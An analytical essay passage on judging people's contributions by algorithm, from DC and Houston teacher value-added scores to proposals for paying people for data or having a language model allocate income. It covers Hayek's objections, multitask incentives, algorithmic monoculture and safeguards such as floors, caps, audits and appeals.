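IMPACT is still in force. DCPS has published 2026–27 guidebooks for staff ranging from special education teachers to custodians, most of whom could never have a value-added score. The Council of the District of Columbia is reconsidering the system for teachers. Its July budget bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), included a working group on teacher evaluation. In October the council invited outside bids for work connected with the group, according to DC Day and Night News' *Notice for Request for Proposal (RFP)* (2026). The group met on 18 November and will meet again on 14 December, then monthly from January, according to DC Day Night's *Notice of Meeting of DCPS Educator Evaluation and Performance Working Group* (2026).

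The Washington Teachers' Union opposed the plan in *Block Chair Mendelson's IMPACT Task Force*, objecting to spending $900,000 on outside advice. It asked the council to repeal a law that stops the union from negotiating over evaluations, because it would rather bargain over IMPACT directly.

Some of the complaints have little to do with statistics. The Washington Informer quotes a teacher who accused a principal of deliberately giving certain people low ratings. It also mentions an American University study that found racial bias in IMPACT. The finding covers the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the bias came from value-added, observations or both. Replacing value-added with more observations could make the ratings easier to understand, but it would give more power to the principals these teachers distrust.

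### Secret scores in Houston

Houston's school district started using value-added scores to evaluate teachers in 2011–12, with a program called EVAAS that it licensed from the software company SAS. Pupils' performance counted for half of a teacher's rating until 2014 and 30 percent the following year. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their EVAAS scores, but 75 to 80 percent of them stayed each year. Still, dozens of teachers accepted severance packages after the district proposed to end their contracts over poor performance and their pupils' lack of progress.

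The teachers' union sued in 2014. SAS treated its formulas and program as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could see them. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that no teacher could reproduce one. Rothstein, an expert witness for the union, had much more access to the program than any teacher would get, but he could not reproduce the scores either.

The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly. It said SAS would have to repeat the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' scores. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". The phrase probably overstates the statistical problem, because correcting one class among thousands would barely change most other scores. But a change of 0.02 could move a teacher from −2.01 to −1.99, out of the lowest category. The refusal is harder to defend,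 because it left a teacher with a known error in a score that could get her dismissed.

In May 2017, the court refused to dismiss the claim that the system violated teachers' right to due process, which includes a fair chance to contest a dismissal. It compared the scores to a drug test on a sample that the laboratory had destroyed, so the accused employee could not have it retested. Knowing the general method was not enough for a teacher to contest a score fairly. This standard goes further than the explanations European courts have required for drivers, because a Houston teacher would also have needed the data behind other teachers' scores.

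The judge rejected the union's other claims, including the claim that using EVAAS was irrational. Rothstein had agreed under questioning that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. An evaluation could therefore be informative enough to use legally but still too secret to justify dismissing someone. The ruling was not a final verdict, and it did not find the scores inaccurate.

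The union also said the district made supervisors adjust their observation ratings to match the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the court did not decide whether it was true. If it was, agreement between the two measures was not evidence that either was accurate.

The two sides settled that October. Houston paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The union's announcement describes a narrower promise, that Houston would not dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. That would still allow a system whose data and calculations teachers could check.

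Texas took control of Houston's schools in 2023. The managers it appointed have since introduced an evaluation system that links pay to teachers' ratings, which again depend partly on pupils' test results.

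## Distributing income across an economy by machine-judged contribution

Teacher scores affected pay and jobs in one school district at a time. Some proposals would use machine estimates of contribution to distribute a large part of a country's income, or even the world's. In one version, AI companies would pay people for the data their models learn from, at prices the two sides negotiate. In another, a language model would decide directly what each person gets.

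### Paying people for their data

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued in the 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that people should be paid for what they contribute online. Lanier later developed the idea with the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff et al., 2018). They objected that companies treat data as "natural exhaust" from people's use of free services. If companies paid for data as they pay for work, they argued, people would have a reason to supply more and better data, and those who lost jobs to AI would have a new source of income and self-respect. Given predictions that AI might automate as many as half of all jobs, they thought data work could become a significant fraction of national income.

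Each person would earn the marginal value of their data, meaning how much it improves a model's predictions. In response to the common objection that extra data soon stops helping, Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues argue that more data also lets models take on harder and more valuable tasks, so the benefit of extra data may fall only slowly or even rise. Even if they are right, each person's share could be very small, as it was with Data Shapley.

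One person can't bargain with Google. In an extract from their book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl propose data unions that could call strikes. Members would reach Facebook through the union's own platform, and the union could shut off access until the company agreed to pay. It would also check the quality of members' data and help them develop their careers. Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?* raises the possibility of a minimum data wage.

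Lanier estimated that a household of four could earn about $20,000 a year from its data. *How do you value data?* (2019), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, which opposes government control of technology, called this far too high. Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $112, and a *Wired* editor who sold his location, health and Facebook data got 0.3 cents.

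The 0.3 cents doesn't measure what everyone's data is worth together, because one person's data is easy to replace and a few powerful buyers can push the price down further. Facebook's revenue is a stronger objection to Lanier's estimate, which comes to $5,000 per person. That is about 45 times what Facebook earned from each user, so most of the money would have to come from something other than advertising. Paying everyone in the United States that much would cost about $1.6 trillion a year, or roughly 8 percent of national output at the time.

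AI services could supply some of that money. In *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI*, Lanier (2023) proposed calculating how much particular inputs influenced a model's output and building a new economics on the results. Boran (2026) reports in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* that Lanier still describes AI as a collaboration among the people whose work went into it. Lanier's proposal depends on training-data attribution, and the attribution methods that need less computation did poorly in the GPT-2 retraining test.

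### Asking a model what each person is worth

In *Citizen Grants GCP* (2025), the developer Victor Porton proposed a system without bargaining. A person registers and links accounts such as GitHub or ORCID, which identifies researchers. A GPT model searches the web for the person's work and outputs the share of the world's GDP, or total annual output, that it would give them if it were distributing all income. Every week or month, the software divides the money in the fund in proportion to these shares. If the fund holds $1,000 and the model assigns one person a millionth of world GDP and the only other registered person three millionths, they get $250 and $750.

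In *Radworks Grant Application*, Porton describes the aim as a salary for everyone who has published research or free software. Porton's case for distributing income this way is mostly practical. Nobody has to write an application, wait for a decision or advertise their work. The model can also count dozens of small projects, each too minor for a grant, even if together they make up most of someone's work.

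Porton also described the app in the GG24 thread where Anas posted a funding model. The app was then in beta and run by one person, who suggested testing it with a small sum such as $1,000. Porton doesn't report in the posts how well it works. Another participant in *A better way to finance DeSci and open source software than grants*, an earlier discussion of the idea, said that the donation platform Giveth already used AI to divide gifts among projects after scanning their updates and social media.

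The best argument for such systems is that existing ones overlook a lot of valuable work, such as the maintenance of open-source software. No committee has time to look for everyone who does it, but a model could read the records of millions of people. Human judges are also inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, as the German law exams and the star ratings for home repairs showed.

A model's bias is easier to measure than a committee's, though that doesn't make the model less biased. Researchers can change the names on 10,000 records, run the model again and compare the results, whereas committee members would remember the first version.

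### Hayek's objection to a single scale

In *Equality, Value, and Merit* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished between the value of a person's work to those who benefit from it and the person's merit, the moral credit they deserve for effort and for making good use of their opportunities. A pianist who would pay to perform may deserve little credit for sacrifice, but audiences still pay a lot for the concert.

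Hayek argued that a free society should pay for value rather than merit. To judge merit, someone would have to know what a person knew, what chances they had and how hard they found the work. We let people choose their own work because they know things about their situation that others don't, and for the same reason others can't judge how well they chose.

A score that measures value avoids this objection. Lanier and Weyl's proposal is meant to measure value, because it pays for the improvement in a model. It is less clear whether Porton's question does, since a model asked what it would *give* someone might also base its answer on effort or need.

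Hayek's other argument applies to both kinds of score. If one judge's opinion determines pay, people have to do what that judge recognises as useful. In a market, an inventor needs to convince only one investor or a few customers, even if everyone else thinks the idea is worthless, but an inventor whose income depends on one model gets nothing until that model rates the idea as useful.

However, markets can't price everything. Anyone can copy free software, so if its developers are to be paid, somebody has to judge how much. Hayek accepted such judgments inside organisations. He wrote that as organisations grow, it becomes harder to determine what each person contributed, and pay increasingly has to depend on managers' opinions. He considered this compatible with freedom as long as many organisations compete and nobody imposes a single scale on the whole society. By that standard, a grant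 fund could use an AI judge, but a government could not use one to set everyone's income.

### Neglecting what the score leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks better than others. One of their examples was paying teachers by their students' test results, which critics feared would make teachers neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

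Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between writing new features (m hours) and helping colleagues (u hours). The total value is 10√m + 10√u, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The score counts only the features.

| Hours on features | Hours helping colleagues | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 28.3 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

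If her pay depends on the score, she spends all ten hours on features. Her score rises by 41 percent, while the value of her work falls by 29 percent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though she faked nothing and the score measures her features perfectly.

Paying her less per point doesn't solve the problem. If she doesn't otherwise care how she divides her time, even a tiny payment per point would make her stop helping colleagues. Under a fixed wage, she loses nothing by dividing her time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job well. Their result assumes that the worker cares only about how much she works in total. Many people also want to help their colleagues, and for them a small incentive would do less harm than a large one.

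A broader score would help more. If it counted her help at half its true value, she would choose the middle row and lose only about 5 percent of the total. A language model might be able to produce such a score by reading her messages to colleagues, but it would have to read a lot of private conversation and would miss help she gave in person.

Employers can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and pay by results mainly in the first, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. This may be why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a salary. An economy-wide score would apply to both jobs, and people might leave the occupations it measured badly.

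### One judge, the same mistake everywhere

Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use the same AI judge, that chance is one in five. Good applicants average two wrongful rejections in either case, but with a shared judge, some applicants get all ten.

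*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes such a judge as a bottleneck that can shut the same people out of many opportunities. Using scoring products from different companies may not prevent this, because the products may share an underlying language model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced a measure of how often different systems exclude the same people. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), that work supports the view that systems built from shared components do so more often.

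*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared judge can also make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate for each employer than the employer's own method. For example, suppose two firms each hire one person from a group that includes one outstanding candidate. An algorithm ranks her first 50 percent of the time and badly underrates her otherwise. Each firm's own recruiter would pick her 40 percent of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her 50 percent of the time. If they use their own recruiters, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent, one of them hires her 64 percent of the time.

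Some researchers think the danger of relying on a single algorithm is exaggerated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether it makes anyone more likely to be excluded everywhere. The paper finds that several algorithms provide better information than a single one if the single one is no better than any of them, so a much more accurate judge might still be worth sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare is not grave. However, total welfare can stay high even if the same few people lose every time.

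The surrounding market can also correct a shared mistake. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a market in which language models arranged freight transport. The models agreed extremely closely on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions. Prices, capacities and ratings all responded to the models' choices. A worker whom one employer undervalues can likewise accept lower pay for a while and prove herself, but if one model decided all incomes, she would have nobody else to approach.

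### Who decides what counts

Whoever chooses the value function decides which work counts. Under the data proposal, the companies that buy data would mostly make that choice. They would pay well for data that improves a product, even if that product is an advertising system that society might be better off without.

In Porton's app, the prompt determines who gets money. It rewards free-software developers, researchers and people who publicise neglected work in those fields, so a nurse who does none of these things would get nothing. That is reasonable for a research fund, but it would be a disaster as a way of distributing all income. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so a change to the prompt that redirected a thousandth of it would move more than $100 billion. Elected governments already move such sums through taxes, but voters can remove those governments from office.

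Porton's own valuation shows how hard it would be to check the model's answers. According to *Meritocracy App*, the project's description, the AI hinted that Porton is probably worth about $1 billion a year. Porton also told the forum that one of his mathematical discoveries would be worth about half of the world economy in 30 years, and he expected an AI to be easier to persuade of this than people who had never heard of the subject. A model that knows obscure mathematics may assess such work more fairly, but it is a poor judge if it is also easy to persuade of false claims.

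Another forum member asked whether the discovery would then get $500 of the first $1,000. Porton replied that the model should set the payment directly, and that the values of large projects may multiply instead of adding up. The second point is correct, and it is the problem Anna and Ben had when their product needed both of them. If hundreds of discoveries are indispensable, each could be worth half the economy. The app scales the model's answers to fit the money available, so one person's pay falls whenever the model's answers for other people rise.

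### People who score near zero

A person's score can be near zero for different reasons. A child or a seriously ill person may produce nothing that others would pay for. A parent's work at home leaves few records. A good translator may make almost no difference to the outcome because a hundred others could do the same job. Some people will also get a low score by mistake.

Even accurate contribution scores would leave many people with no income, because they don't measure what people need. Hayek supported provision for people who are weak or infirm or who suffer an unforeseeable disaster. He also warned that life would be much harder for unsuccessful people in a society where everyone took a low income as proof of low merit. An official score could have the same effect, even if its designers insisted that it measured value rather than merit.

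### Dividing credit between a person and an AI

Much office work now passes through AI before a manager sees it. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) describes a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, of whom 63 percent said it had become harder to judge an employee's original contribution. Monday.com, which sells work-management software, commissioned the survey. Most of the managers had already changed how they evaluated staff. Of those, 63 percent gave more weight to critical thinking, and 75 percent rewarded how often someone used AI, which is another case of paying for the task that is easiest to measure.

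Even with perfect records, there would be no obvious way to divide the credit. Suppose an analyst alone can produce a report worth 20, an AI alone can produce one worth 70, and together they can produce one worth 100. The analyst's leave-one-out value is 30 and her Shapley value is 25. If a new model can produce a report worth 95 alone, but the joint report is still worth 100, her leave-one-out value drops to 5 and her Shapley value to 12.5. A system that paid people by such scores could therefore cut their pay when AI improved, even if their work hadn't changed.

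A system that distributes income by contribution would also have to decide who gets the AI's share. Lanier would give much of it to the people whose data trained the model. The AI company would claim some for its computers and engineers, and the employer of an analyst who used the model would claim some because it paid for the subscription.

A monday.com executive suggests that managers record who framed the problem, who challenged the AI's output and who made the final decision. This would give them better evidence than a polished report does. Still, an employee who knew about the rule could challenge the AI over trivial points just to have the challenges recorded.

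### Designs that limit the damage

A *guaranteed floor* would protect people from the worst errors. If a fund divided half its money equally and half by score, someone wrongly scored at zero would still get half the average payment. Someone with an average score who doubled it by cheating would get 1.5 times the honest payment instead of twice as much. But extra honest work would also add only half as much to a person's payment. Nobody appears to have tested machine-scored income with a floor, so the case for it rests on arithmetic, like the earlier case for paying authors mostly flat amounts when influence scores are inaccurate.

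*Capping the stakes* limits how much a score can change someone's pay. If ratings could have changed pay by at most 2 percent, the racial pay gap on the home-services platform would have been much smaller. A cap can even solve the programmer's problem, provided her employer knows where to set it. If her bonus stopped growing at 22.4 points, she would have no reason to spend a sixth hour on features. But a cap may also give up some benefits, since Washington's teacher evaluations suggest that large stakes can improve behaviour.

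Using several judges works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten judges are each typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 3 points, which is better than a single judge who is typically wrong by 5. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average is wrong by about 7 points, and the single judge is better. Yang and colleagues found that errors within one family of models can be even more closely correlated. It may also be hard to make language models answer differently from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment with coordination games in which models kept giving similar answers even when they would have earned more by differing, while people adapted.

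Porton plans to reword the prompt several times, discard the extreme answers, and average the rest. That should make it harder to design hidden instructions that fool the model, but it won't remove mistakes the model makes consistently. Ten separate funds with different judges and their own money would offer more protection, because a person whom one fund overlooked could still get money from another.

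Random audits can measure the error rate with relatively few checks. If experts can tell whether a score is badly wrong, checking 1,000 randomly chosen people would show the share of bad scores to within about three percentage points, even in a system that covers a billion people. Audits are less effective as a deterrent. If auditors check 5 percent of people and catch every cheat among them, cheating would be unprofitable only if the fine were more than 19 times the gain. Fines that large would be dangerous if auditors sometimes mistook honest people for cheats. Porton's proposal includes manual checks of the 100 highest earners, which could catch some cheats but would miss anyone the model had wrongly scored at zero.

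The evidence for *appeals* is the most direct, because many of the deactivated platform workers in Texas later cleared their names. But people need to see the data and calculations behind their scores, which Houston's teachers couldn't. Handling appeals need not take an impractical number of reviewers. If 1 percent of 100 million people appealed each year and each case took two hours, about 1,100 full-time reviewers could handle them. If the same model reviews an appeal, it will probably repeat its mistake. Porton originally wanted to automate appeals after an early period of human review, but accepted another participant's suggestion of permanent community oversight.

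The safest design uses scores only to prompt human review, but it has not been properly tested in any of these systems. Reviewers may simply accept the model's score, so they should form their own opinion before they see it. An economy has no committee that reviews everyone's income, so using this design would mean giving up on distributing income by score. But a grant committee could use a model to search for programmers who maintain important software without pay, and then examine the hundred most promising cases itself.
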